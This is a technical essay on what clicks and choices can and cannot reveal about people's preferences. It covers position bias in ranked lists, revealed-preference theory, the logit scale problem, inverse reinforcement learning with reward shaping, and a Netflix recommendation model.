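Strategic behavior undermines an assumption built into most recommenders, that a person's reaction to an item depends on the item and not on the algorithm that chose it. In the music experiment, the songs came from the same pool, but people changed how often they pressed "like" after reading a sentence about the software. If a real platform announces that it will give more weight to viewing time, or if users start to suspect it, the number of likes may fall even though nobody's taste has changed. A model trained on the old likes would then treat the drop as a loss of interest.

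## Why does more data of the same kind not remove the ambiguity?

When the number of likes on a platform falls, users may have lost interest in the content, or they may have stopped believing that likes affect their recommendations. If both explanations give the same probability to every possible record of likes, they are observationally equivalent, and collecting likes for another year will not help the platform choose between them. A different kind of data might distinguish them. For example, if the platform told half its users that likes do affect recommendations, only the second explanation would predict likes to recover in that half.

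### Hidden causes that fit equally well

Some recommenders try to separate a person's lasting tastes from the passing effects of circumstances that nobody recorded. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, describe such a model $M$ as having three parts: a probability distribution over the hidden circumstances, a rule for how circumstances change preferences, and a rule that converts preferences into a score for each item. They call two models $M$ and $\tilde M$ observationally equivalent if

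$$p_M(y \mid x) = p_{\tilde M}(y \mid x)$$

for every pattern of interactions $y$ and everything the platform knows about the user, $x$.

Suppose a viewer's score for documentaries is $T$, a lasting taste for watching things, and the score for comedies is $T + W$, where $W$ is the extra appeal of comedy on tired evenings. Let $T = 3$, and let $W$ be 0 when the viewer is rested and 2 when the viewer is tired. Documentaries then score 3 every evening, while comedies score 3 on rested evenings and 5 on tired ones. Now define $T' = T + W$, and let comedies score $T'$ and documentaries $T' - W$. The scores are the same, but in this second model tiredness makes the viewer keener to watch anything at all and puts them off documentaries by the same amount. The platform has no record of tiredness, so it can't check whether the viewer's general taste for watching stays constant.

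Wang and colleagues prove that this is possible for any model of this type if its parts can take any form. Their proposition, which they call "preference entanglement," describes two changes an analyst can make. The first is to relabel the hidden circumstances, for instance by stretching the scale of tiredness, and adjust the next rule to compensate. The second is to mix the lasting and passing components, as in the example, and undo the mixture when computing the scores. Both changes leave the predicted interactions exactly the same at every sample size.

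One might hope to exclude the second story by requiring the hidden causes to be statistically independent. $T'$ and $W$ are not independent, since $W$ is part of $T'$. But independence is not enough either. Suppose that $T$ and $W$ vary independently across evenings, each following a standard bell curve, and define

$$U = \frac{T+W}{\sqrt2}, \qquad V = \frac{T-W}{\sqrt2}.$$

Like $T$ and $W$, $U$ and $V$ are independent and follow standard bell curves. The comedy score is $\sqrt2\,U$ and the documentary score is $(U+V)/\sqrt2$, so a model built on $U$ and $V$ predicts the same choices as one built on $T$ and $W$, even though $U$ and $V$ are each half lasting taste and half tiredness.

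Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove the general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Their theorem states that for two or more independent hidden factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$, with joint density $\prod_i p(z_i)$, there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, even though a change in any one original factor changes every new factor almost everywhere. For example, if the factors follow bell curves and form a round cloud of points, rotating the cloud leaves its distribution unchanged. If the factors have other distributions, one can stretch each into a bell curve, rotate, and reverse the stretching. An algorithm that has only the data generated by $z$ therefore cannot determine whether $z$ or $f(z)$ produced them.

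To test how much this matters in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of simple images with known factors, such as an object's shape and position. Random starting values and tuning settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and the team could not tell which models had separated the factors well unless they used labels for the true factors. The experiments used images rather than human behavior, and the theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for factors that are not independent. They also say that separating the factors may still be possible in practice if an analyst makes assumptions that match structure in the real data.

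Wang and colleagues assume that the platform's information about users varies enough to shift the hidden circumstances in many different ways, and they fix the mathematical form in which circumstances affect preferences. They also assume that two different states of preference never give the same scores to all items. Under these conditions, they prove that the preferences that depend on circumstances are identified, apart from the order and scale of the components. The proof relies heavily on the last condition, which rules out in advance the case in which two states of mind lead to the same behavior.

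Wang and colleagues' recommender beat thirteen others on all twelve measures of ranking quality when conditions changed between training and use, for example from weekdays to weekends. Its gains over the best competitor ranged from 2.7% to 25.6%, which is good evidence of better prediction. But nobody knows the true hidden circumstances of the people in the two real data sets, from the delivery platform Meituan and the review site Yelp, so the rankings can't show whether the model recovered them. Wang and colleagues also treat their tests on real data as tests of prediction.

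### Attention and attractiveness

For clicks on a ranked list, different data can remove one important ambiguity. The usual model says that people click on an item if they look at it and find it attractive. If $e_k$ is the chance that a person examines position $k$, and $a_i$ is the chance that they click on item $i$ once they have seen it, then

$$P(\text{click on } i \text{ at } k) = e_k \, a_i.$$

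Suppose a site always shows item A in position 1 and item B in position 2, and people click on A 30% of the time and on B 15% of the time. The items may be equally attractive, with half as many people looking at position 2, or everyone may look at both positions and B may be half as attractive.

| | $e_1$ | $e_2$ | $a_A$ | $a_B$ | A in position 1 | B in position 2 | A in position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
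| Equal items | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Equal attention | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 30% | 15% | 30% |

Both models fit the log perfectly, and so do others. Even if we assume that everyone looks at position 1, B's attractiveness could be anything from 0.15 to 1, or from half of A's to more than three times A's. As with liking and habit, more visits make the two click rates more precise, but the site still has only two equations for four unknowns.

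The last column shows where the models disagree. If the site puts A in position 2 and people click on it 15% of the time, the second model is wrong. A's attractiveness cancels when we divide its two click rates, so $e_2/e_1 = 0.15/0.30 = 0.5$, which means position 2 gets half the attention of position 1. B also got 15% in position 2, so it is exactly as attractive as A. A few thousand visits with the items in a new order can therefore distinguish the models, even though a million visits in the old order could not.

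The swap does not determine the overall scale of the looking and clicking rates. Perhaps everyone looks at position 1, half look at position 2, and 30% of those who see either item click on it, or only 60% look at position 1, 30% look at position 2, and half of those who see an item click on it. Both predict click rates of 30%, 15% and 15%. The difference matters to a site that wants to know whether people care for either item at all, but not to one that only needs to put items in order.

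### Linking positions through shared items

For longer lists, *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact condition for when there are enough swaps under the product model. The condition uses a graph with a dot for each position and a line between two dots if the same item has appeared in both positions. Attractiveness is identified, up to the overall scale, if and only if the lines form a path between every two dots.

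The proof is short. Suppose a rival model with values $e'$ and $a'$ predicts the same click rates. If item $i$ has appeared in positions $j$ and $k$, then $e_j a_i = e'_j a'_i$ and $e_k a_i = e'_k a'_i$, and therefore

$$\frac{e'_j}{e_j} = \frac{a_i}{a'_i} = \frac{e'_k}{e_k}.$$

If the same item appears in two positions, a rival explanation must rescale attention by the same factor in both. If shared items connect all the positions, that factor applies everywhere, and only the overall scale remains open. But suppose a site swaps items between positions 1 and 2, and between 3 and 4, but never moves anything from the top pair to the bottom pair. An analyst can then halve the attractiveness of every item in the bottom pair and double the attention there (as long as no probability exceeds 1) without changing any click rate. Moving a single item from position 2 to position 3, and collecting enough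 clicks on it there, rules this out. In general, if the positions in a log fall into $K$ separate groups, connecting them takes only $K - 1$ such moves.

Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated clicks with two unconnected groups of positions. Three standard methods predicted the click rates almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. But their estimates of attractiveness correlated with the true values at only 0.58 to 0.83 on average, compared with 0.52 for a method that ignored position. More clicks did not help. After one well-chosen swap, the correlations rose to between 0.98 and 1. Site operators who don't want to move items can instead assume that two neighboring positions get equal attention. In the simulation, this assumption gave a correlation of 0.975, nearly as high as with the swap.

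Attention depends on more than position, and each further influence makes the condition harder to meet. In a large log of real web searches, Chen and colleagues treated every combination of position and type of search result as a separate influence, and found that the 20,704 combinations fell into 2,900 unconnected groups. In two partly simulated data sets, everything stayed connected when position was the only influence, but as few as 20 kinds of context in one and 200 in the other were enough to break the connections. Adding haste, fatigue or mood to the forward model would make it more realistic, but would also divide the same log into more groups, which need more links. Some of those links would be hard to create, because a site can move a video from position 1 to position 2 but can't control whether the viewer is tired.

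### Similar items and wrong models

The same item does not always have to change places. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, study a related model that is common in industry, in which position and attractiveness add up instead of multiplying. The sum, $\theta_k + r(x)$, is the logarithm of the odds of a click, where $\theta_k$ is the effect of position $k$ and $r(x)$ the attractiveness of an item with features $x$, such as its topic and length. A rival model can raise $\theta_k$ by some amount $\Delta_k$ if it lowers the attractiveness of every item shown there by the same amount. But suppose that items with features $x_1$ and $x_2$ have appeared in positions $j$ and $k$, and that in both models attractiveness changes by at most $L$ for each unit of difference between features. Then

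$$|\Delta_j - \Delta_k| \le 2L\,\|x_1 - x_2\|.$$

Two nearly identical cooking videos in different positions provide almost the same information as one video shown in both positions, if the analyst assumes that similar items have similar appeal. If the analyst instead gives every item its own separate value, no amount of data from a single fixed ranking will identify those values.

Earlier research found that the better a company's existing ranking, the worse the models trained on its clicks. Hager and colleagues wanted to explain why. They prove that if a model is identified and can match the true click probabilities, the ranking that produced the data does not affect what the model would learn from unlimited clicks. If the model is wrong, though, a ranking that keeps certain items in certain positions can make the error worse. For example, editors may put a story at the top because they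 know it is important, but the model has no information about its importance. The story gets more clicks than expected from its recorded features, and the model may attribute the extra clicks to the top position.

In one simulation, the ranking used 136 features of each item, but the model had only 100 of them. The model's estimates of the position effects were wrong, and they got worse as the ranking became less random. Giving more weight to rare placements reduced the error but did not remove it, and it had no effect when the ranking never varied. Every simulation used a million user sessions for training, so the error was not caused by a shortage of clicks.

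Jacob Steinhardt argues more generally, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, that a model of the wrong form may predict well and still give wrong values for hidden quantities, however much data it has. His simplest illustration is a straight line fitted to a curve. If the true relationship is $y = x^2$, data from a narrow range around $x = 1$ give a slope of about 2, and data from around $x = 3$ give a slope of about 6. Collecting more points around $x = 1$ only makes the analyst surer that the slope is about 2. He also describes a model that infers people's tastes from the drinks they buy but has no record of the temperature. People want cold drinks on warm days, so the model may attribute the preference to anything in the data that correlates with warm weather, or underestimate how sure people are of what they like.

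Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions across many different situations, including ones that an analyst would have to create. If the model predicts well in all of them, it has to be right about any part of the hidden variable that would change behavior in at least one of them, though this does not guarantee that the whole variable matches reality. The swap is a small example, since it creates a situation in which the two accounts of item B predict different click rates.

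### What people look at

Early evidence on how position affects clicks came from eye tracking. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) asked 34 students to answer ten questions with Google, and recorded usable eye movements for 29. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. Google may have put the better result first, so in a second round the researchers secretly switched the top two results for some participants, and asked judges which of the two summaries on the results page looked more relevant.

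Both relevance and position affected clicks. In the switched lists, when judges preferred the first result, participants clicked only on the first in 15 searches and only on the second in one. When judges preferred the second result, participants still clicked only on the first in ten searches and only on the second in seven. These numbers are small, and this round produced usable eye-tracking data for only 16 people across all its conditions. Joachims and colleagues conclude that people trust the search engine's order, and that this trust influences which of the results they have seen they click on.

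This finding complicates the product model, in which position affects only whether people look. If position also affects trust, the ratio of 0.5 in the worked example may combine a drop in attention to 80% with a drop in trust to 62.5%. A site can still rank the items correctly if trust changes the clicks on every item by the same factor. But if coming first makes people trust a doubtful item more and makes no difference to a good one, a ratio measured with the good item would be wrong for the doubtful one. Chen and colleagues leave this kind of trust to future work.

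Joachims and colleagues took a more cautious approach than estimating attractiveness. When someone skipped the second result and clicked on the third, the researchers inferred only that the person preferred the third. In the first round, these inferences agreed with the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 89.5% of the time. Agreement remained around 80% when the researchers switched the top two results or reversed the whole list. A click alone was weak evidence of a page's relevance, but a click combined with a skip was fairly good evidence of which of two summaries looked better.

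### Clicks from outside the list

All these corrections require a record of where people came across each item, which a recommender's log may not contain. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited a mobile news app's records from January to June 2026. For 11,440 clicks, the app had also stored a list of recommendations for the same user and day, but only 11.29% of the clicked articles were on that list. Most of this overlap would be expected by chance, since lists of the same length drawn at random from the day's recommended articles would have contained 9.13% of the clicked articles. Of all the clicks Park could match to an article, 65.4% came through headline sections, and most of the others came through category tabs, the home feed and newsroom pages.

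The audit does not show that the recommendations failed. The logs record which lists the app generated but not whether anyone saw them, and Park could not tell whether a list came before or after a click on the same day. The figures also come from a single app. But an analyst with only this app's recommendation lists and clicks would not know the position in which people found most of the articles they opened, even with more months of the same records.

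### What the correction leaves out

A site with the right model, a complete record and plenty of swaps knows how likely people are to click on an item once they have seen it, at least relative to other items. But clickbait raises that chance too. Suppose two headlines about the same council meeting, "Council approves Mill Street cycle lane" and "You won't believe what the council did to Mill Street," are each clicked by 30% of the people who see them. However often the site swaps the two, it will find them equally attractive, even though most readers of the first article may get what they wanted and most readers of the second may feel cheated.

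Under the earlier rule, a person clicks if $p\,v > c$, and an item's attractiveness is the share of people for whom this holds. A misleading headline raises $p$, how likely the reader thinks they are to find what they want, without improving the page. Because the headline stays with the item in every position, swapping positions cannot distinguish a high $p$ from a high $v$.

Joachims and colleagues found possible evidence of this in their search data. They asked judges to rate the pages as well as the summaries. Most of their rules for inferring preferences from clicks agreed slightly less often with the page ratings than with the summary ratings, by about three percentage points on average. The exception was the rule that when someone clicks on two results, the one clicked later is better. It agreed with the judges 46.9% of the time about the summaries and 64.3% of the time about the pages.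 The difference was not statistically significant, but Joachims and colleagues plausibly suggest that people first click on a result whose summary makes the page look better than it is, then go back disappointed and try another.

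## What can be recovered if people are assumed to choose rationally?

Swapping the items on a page shows which headline attracts more clicks, but not which article readers value more. To infer values from clicks, an analyst needs an assumption about how people choose. Economists have most studied the assumption that people choose the available option they rank highest. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on this idea. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the purchase reveals that they prefer the basket they bought. Samuelson wanted a theory that did not depend on measuring satisfaction, and his method needs only prices and purchases.

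### When purchases fit a ranking

In 1967 Sydney Afriat published a theorem about when a finite list of purchases could have come from someone maximizing a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred baskets of goods. Suppose a customer of an online shop spends $10 a week on films and albums. Films cost $1 and albums $2 in the first week, and the prices are swapped in the second. The customer buys two films and four albums in week one, then four films and two albums in week two. Each basket cost $10 when the customer bought it and would have cost $8 in the other week. If more is better, the first purchase implies that the customer prefers the first basket, and the second purchase implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both. Afriat proved that if a list of purchases contains no cycle of this kind, among any number of baskets, some utility function fits it.

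Now suppose the customer buys four films and three albums in week one, and three films and four albums in week two. Each basket again cost $10 but would have cost $11 in the other week, so the customer never turned down one of them for the other. Afriat's theorem gives inequalities that the utilities must satisfy. If $p_t$ is the list of prices in week $t$ and $x_t$ the basket bought, then for every pair of weeks

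$$U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t),$$

where the positive number $\lambda_t$ is the value of an extra dollar in week $t$. With both $\lambda$s set to 1, the inequalities require only that $U_1$ and $U_2$ differ by at most 1. The customer may prefer the basket with more films, prefer the one with more albums, or like both equally. Purchases at other prices would narrow this down, but they would never fix the numbers themselves. Any change to the utilities that keeps the baskets in the same order, such as doubling every number, predicts the same purchases.

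### Strong preferences and careful choices

People also choose inconsistently. Someone who picks film A over film B on 80 evenings out of 100 has contradicted themselves by Samuelson's standard. The usual remedy is to add random error through the logit rule, which computer scientists call softmax:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u_A-u_B)}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures consistency. If it is zero, the person chooses as if by tossing a coin, and if it is very large, they almost always take the better option. Solving the formula for an 80 to 20 split gives

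$$\beta(u_A-u_B) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

The data determine only the product of $\beta$ and the utility difference. A careful chooser with $\beta = 10$ and a utility difference of 0.139 produces the same split as a careless one with $\beta = 1$ and a difference of 1.39. Adding more films does not help, since an analyst can multiply every utility by ten and divide $\beta$ by ten without changing the predicted choices. This matters when people's wishes conflict. If one member of a couple chooses A 80% of the time and the other chooses B 80% of the time, a platform that suggests one film for both of them can't tell who would mind more if the other's film were suggested.

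Economists often attribute the randomness to influences they don't observe, such as mood, rather than to mistakes. Under this interpretation, the "careless" chooser may not be careless, but the formula and the ambiguity are the same.

Prices can provide a common scale. Suppose the shop raises the price of A until the person chooses each film half the time. If this takes $1, then A is worth $1 more than B to them and $\beta$ is 1.39 per dollar. If it takes $5, then A is worth $5 more and $\beta$ is about 0.28 per dollar. Comparing two people this way assumes that a dollar matters equally to both. The method also needs prices, and most feeds charge nothing per item. The time a person takes to decide may also help.

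If an analyst knows $\beta$, choices with random errors reveal more than perfectly consistent ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options, while logit errors also reveal the distances between them. Suppose a person chooses A over B 80% of the time, and B over C 80% of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1 in each case. The differences in value add, so the odds multiply, and the rule predicts odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, or about 94%, which an analyst can check. But Skalse and colleagues stress that the extra information depends heavily on the errors having exactly this form.

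### Beliefs and values

The logit rule does not separate what people want from what they expect to get. Under the earlier rule for clicking, $pv > c$, a click gave only a lower limit for the value $v$. Under the logit rule, with many choices, a known $\beta$ and a known cost, the analyst can recover the expected value $pv$ exactly, but not $p$ and $v$ separately. For example, a 0.2 chance of a benefit of 10 and a 0.8 chance of a benefit of 2.5 both have an expected value of 2.

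The two users need different things from a platform. Convincing the doubtful user that the page contains what they are looking for would raise its expected value from 2 to 10. For the confident user, the expected value would rise only to 2.5, so the platform would do better to find something that person values more.

According to Manski's *Measuring Expectations* (2004), economists usually assume a particular kind of expectation, for example that people's beliefs match the true frequencies, because the same choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. If 80% of such pages deliver what their headlines promise, the analyst sets $p = 0.8$ and concludes that $v = 2.5$. For a user who believes the chance is 0.2, this estimate is too low by a factor of four. Manski argues that researchers should instead ask people for their subjective probabilities and use the answers to test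 or relax such assumptions.

Observing bets is a less direct way to measure beliefs, and it requires an assumption about values. Suppose a woman will pay at most $4 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains. If we ignore her attitude to risk, she seems to think the chance of rain is 40%. But if a dollar is worth twice as much to her on a wet day, when she needs a taxi, the same price implies that she thinks the chance is only 25%.

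Repeated choices can sometimes separate beliefs from preferences. An, Hu and Xiao (2018) prove that in certain models of repeated choice, the probability of each choice identifies both people's preferences and their expectations about what will happen next, even if those expectations are wrong. They apply the method to American data on women's decisions about whether to work. The models assume much that a single click would not reveal, including a specific rule for how people choose and plan.

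### Rewards in a sequence of choices

Planning matters because people may choose something now for the sake of what it leads to. Computer scientists describe such situations with a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ gives the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and ending up in state $s'$. The agent maximizes the expected total

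$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning starts with rewards and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behavior and looks for the rewards behind it.

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. This set always includes the function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal when there is no reward to gain. To avoid such answers, Ng and Russell choose a reward function that makes the observed policy better than its alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This choice works like the penalty in regularization. It gives a usable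 answer, but the behavior doesn't show that the agent's true margins are wide.

Under the logit rule, an agent with zero reward would choose at random, so non-random choices rule out the zero reward. But they don't rule out other, more plausible reward functions. For example, an app might let a user either watch a funny clip, which ends the session, or start a language lesson. Halfway through the lesson, the user can finish it or give up, and either choice ends the session. Two users, Ana and Ben, both discount the second step by $\gamma = 0.9$.

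| Event | Reward for Ana | Reward for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the clip | 1 | 1 |
| Starts the lesson | 0 | 1.8 |
| Finishes the lesson | 2 | 0 |
| Gives up halfway | 0 | −2 |

Ana gets nothing from starting a lesson but values having finished it. Ben enjoys starting lessons, gets nothing from finishing them, and hates giving up. A completed lesson is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ to Ana and $1.8 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1.8$ to Ben. Both prefer it to the clip by 0.8, and halfway through, both prefer finishing to giving up by 2. If they are also equally consistent, they will choose every action with the same probability, so an observer could not tell them apart however many sessions they watched.

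Ben's rewards come from Ana's by a formula that computer scientists call potential-based reward shaping:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. Here it is 2 for being halfway through the lesson and 0 otherwise, so starting the lesson adds $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ to the reward, while finishing it or giving up subtracts 2. Over a whole sequence, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, shaping is the only kind of change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies when nothing more is known about the environment.

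Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much freedom remains for agents who choose by a version of the logit rule that takes future choices into account. They write the reward for an action as $f(s,a)$, averaged over the states it may lead to. For any policy $\pi$, the reward functions that would produce it are

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

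where $T$ gives the probabilities of moving between states and $\lambda$ is the amount of noise in the agent's choices, equivalent to $1/\beta$. The function $v$, which gives the total value of being in each state, can be anything at all. With 100 states and five actions in each, there are 500 rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only 400 independent numbers and leaves 100 free.

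Cao and colleagues also observe that a popular family of methods in effect sets $v$ to a constant, which assumes that the agent does not look ahead. A recommender that converts click rates directly into liking relies on the same assumption, so it would infer that someone who skips a cat video to avoid a feed full of cats does not enjoy cat videos.

### Seeing the same person in different circumstances

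Economists had met the same difficulty in dynamic discrete choice. In 1987 John Rust modeled how Harold Zurcher, the maintenance manager at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace bus engines. Replacing an engine cost money now but saved on repairs and breakdowns later. In 1994 Rust pointed out that such choices alone do not identify both how much people value outcomes and how much they discount the future.

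Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that an analyst who assumes a discount factor, a distribution for the random influences on choice, and the value of one reference option in every state can recover the values of the other options from the observed probabilities. In the example, if the analyst assumes that watching the clip is worth 1 and giving up is worth 0, only Ana's rewards fit. But one of the main differences between Ana and Ben is whether giving up is neutral or painful, so an analyst who got this wrong for Ben would attribute Ana's rewards to him and find no conflict with the data.

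Cao and colleagues replace the reference option with a second set of observations. Suppose that on hurried days both users apply a discount factor of 0.4 to the next step instead of 0.9. A completed lesson is then worth $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ to Ana, who switches to the clip. It is still worth 1.8 to Ben, who keeps starting lessons. Cao and colleagues consider two agents that have the same reward function but different discount factors, or environments that respond differently to their actions. They prove that if these circumstances differ enough, at most one reward function fits both agents, up to the addition of a constant.

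The proof assumes that the analyst knows the discount factors, the transition probabilities and the noise level $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is unknown, the logit scale problem returns, because doubling $\lambda$, every $v$ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged. The circumstances must also differ enough for the answer to be stable. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the second observation would separate Ana's value for the lesson from Ben's by only 0.02. Cao and colleagues say that this stability is often a key requirement in practice, since analysts must estimate policies from limited data.

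A fixed end to the session can also provide the missing information, as long as the rewards stay the same throughout. Suppose Ana and Ben have to go to bed in two minutes, which is enough time to start a lesson but not to finish it. If neither minds being interrupted, starting is worth 0 to Ana, so she watches the clip, and 1.8 to Ben, so he starts the lesson. But if Ben minds being interrupted as much as giving up, starting is worth $1.8 - 0.9 \times 2 = 0$ to him as well, and the two are indistinguishable again. Cao and colleagues therefore assume that the analyst knows the value of each state at the end.

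Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an observer who can place the agent in any environment. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. In practice, an app's designers can remove a button or turn off autoplay, but they can't place users in any environment they choose, and the new design may change what users enjoy.

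None of these methods identifies the constant, because adding 5 to every reward, including the reward for leaving the app, doesn't change behavior. A person's choices can show that they like one video more than another, or more than leaving, but not whether they are enjoying the evening.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues compare several sources of data by asking which changes to the reward function would leave each source unchanged. They assume unlimited data, a known environment, and, where choices are noisy, a known $\beta$.

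| Data | What remains open about the rewards |
|---|---|
| All the actions that a perfect planner might take | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Actions of a planner with logit errors | Shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Comparisons, with logit errors, between complete sequences | Shaping that treats all starting states alike, and rewards for events that can never be reached |
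| Comparisons, with logit errors, between sequences of any length | Only the rewards for impossible events |

In the last row, people compare short stretches of experience, including single events. They could say whether they prefer starting a lesson to watching a clip, and Ana and Ben would give different answers. Comparisons of complete sequences would not distinguish them, since the whole sequences are worth the same to both. How much this helps depends on whether people judge each stretch by the rewards within it. If Ana compared the first halves of two lessons and counted the satisfaction she expected from finishing, her answers could look like Ben's.

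The division among outcomes in the second row matters for clickbait and other gambles. Suppose a thumbnail leads to a good video half the time and a dull one otherwise. A user who gets 4 from the good video and 0 from the dull one expects 2 from a click, as does a user who gets 2 from either. If the platform raises the chance of a good video to 90%, the first user's expected reward rises to 3.6 and the second's stays at 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on outcomes and the probabilities of outcomes change, behavior in the old environment may place essentially no limit on the expected rewards in the new one.

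Some uses of a reward function don't require the true one. In an unchanged environment, the same actions are best under Ana's rewards and Ben's, so a program that only has to choose the best action can use either. Skalse and colleagues find that, for most of the data sources they study, the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter for finding an optimal policy in the same environment. They also acknowledge that people are rarely perfect planners or planners with logit errors, so methods built on these assumptions often use the wrong forward model.

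### Taste and recommendation on Netflix

A recommender changes its users' environment all the time, so a company may want to know what people would watch if it recommended something else. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, built a model of viewing on Netflix for this purpose. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix at the time, and the sixth was a paid contractor. In the model, the utility of title $j$ to user $i$ on day $t$ is

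$$u_{ijt} = a_{ijt} + \sum_r b_{jr}\,\mathbb{1}[\,j \text{ is recommended to } i \text{ in area } r\,] + \varepsilon_{ijt}.$$

The first term, $a_{ijt}$, is the user's taste for the title, which the model estimates from what the user has watched before. The second is a bonus for appearing in a prominent area of the home page, such as the large banner at the top. The third is the kind of random influence that produces the logit rule. Each day the user watches the title with the highest utility, unless not watching Netflix has a higher utility.

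Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to want them anyway, which makes it hard to separate taste from the effect of the recommendation. Suppose 3% of a certain kind of user watch a documentary when Netflix recommends it. Ignoring other titles, the log odds of watching are −3.48, which equals $a + b$. If Netflix always recommends the documentary to these users, that figure could reflect taste alone, or a weaker taste plus a strong bonus from the recommendation. If Netflix sometimes leaves the documentary out, and 1% of the same kind of user watch it then, taste alone gives −4.60 and the bonus is the difference, 1.12.

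Zielnicki and colleagues rely on such omissions. They assume that once they account for the information available to Netflix's recommender, the remaining variation in who sees a title is unrelated to who wants it. They have good reason to assume this, because Netflix randomly varies its recommendations to learn from the results. They estimated the model on about two million American users over 35 days in early 2025.

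They then tested it with a separate experiment. For five weeks, Netflix made some categories of titles more visible and others less visible to eight randomly chosen groups of about a million users each. The team measured how much viewing moved to other titles, and how much left Netflix, when titles became less visible. The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the results. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to ordinary viewing, because the test required predicting what people would do when the page changed.

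According to the model, replacing Netflix's recommender with random recommendations would reduce engagement (the chance that a user watches anything on a given day) by 16%. Recommending the most popular titles to everyone would reduce it by 12%, and using an algorithm similar to the one Netflix had ten years earlier would reduce it by 4%. The last two alternatives would also concentrate viewing on far fewer titles.

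Zielnicki and colleagues also ask why users who are recommended a title are so much more likely to watch it than an average user who isn't. They attribute 51.3% of the difference to the targeted users' greater existing interest in the title, 6.8% to the effect of recommending it to an average user, and 41.9% to the larger effect that a recommendation has on the users Netflix chooses. The 41.9% depends partly on the form of the model, which gives everyone the same bonus for the same title in the same place. A bonus that triples the odds raises a 1% chance of watching to about 3%, and a 10% chance to 25%, so the model predicts a larger increase for the more interested user. If interested users had often already decided to watch the title, a recommendation might affect them less than the model predicts. Zielnicki and colleagues warn readers to keep the shared bonus in mind when interpreting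 such results.

The model separates the influence of recommendations from everything else that makes people watch, which includes more than liking. Someone who plays the same sitcom every night out of habit will appear to have a strong taste for it. The model also fixes the randomness of choices at the same level for all users, so a person who chooses haphazardly will appear to have weak tastes. Finally, it measures every title against not watching Netflix that day, whose average utility it sets to zero, so a subscriber with nothing else to do will seem to like every title more.

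The bonus is ambiguous too, because the model combines two effects. A recommendation may tell users that a title exists, or suggest that they in particular would enjoy it. Zielnicki and colleagues say the implications for users' welfare depend on the explanation, and they decline to make precise claims about how much the recommendations benefit users.

### Reading the order of clicks

In *IncVNM*, Wei and Liu (2026) try to recover utilities from clicks on products with uncertain outcomes, such as shares. They assume that people click first on the product they like best, then on the next best, and stop when nothing else interests them. If a user clicks on three out of eight shares, Wei and Liu infer that the user likes the first at least as much as the second, the second at least as much as the third, and the third at least as much as each of the other five.

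The system then looks for a utility function $u$ that puts the expected utilities in this order. Since adding a constant to $u$ or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the order, Wei and Liu fix its values at the lowest and highest possible returns. Suppose these are −5% and 10%, with $u(-5) = 0$ and $u(10) = 1$. If a user clicks on a share that always returns 2% before one that has returned −5% and 10% equally often, then $u(2) \ge 0.5$. For someone indifferent to risk, $u(2)$ would be $7/15$, or about 0.47, so the user appears to dislike risk somewhat.

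This conclusion assumes that the user expects future returns to match past ones. If the user thinks the second share has a 40% chance of returning 10%, the click implies only that $u(2) \ge 0.4$, and the user may not mind risk at all. Many functions $u$ satisfy either inequality. Wei and Liu choose the one closest to the system's previous estimate, so the result depends partly on the initial estimate.

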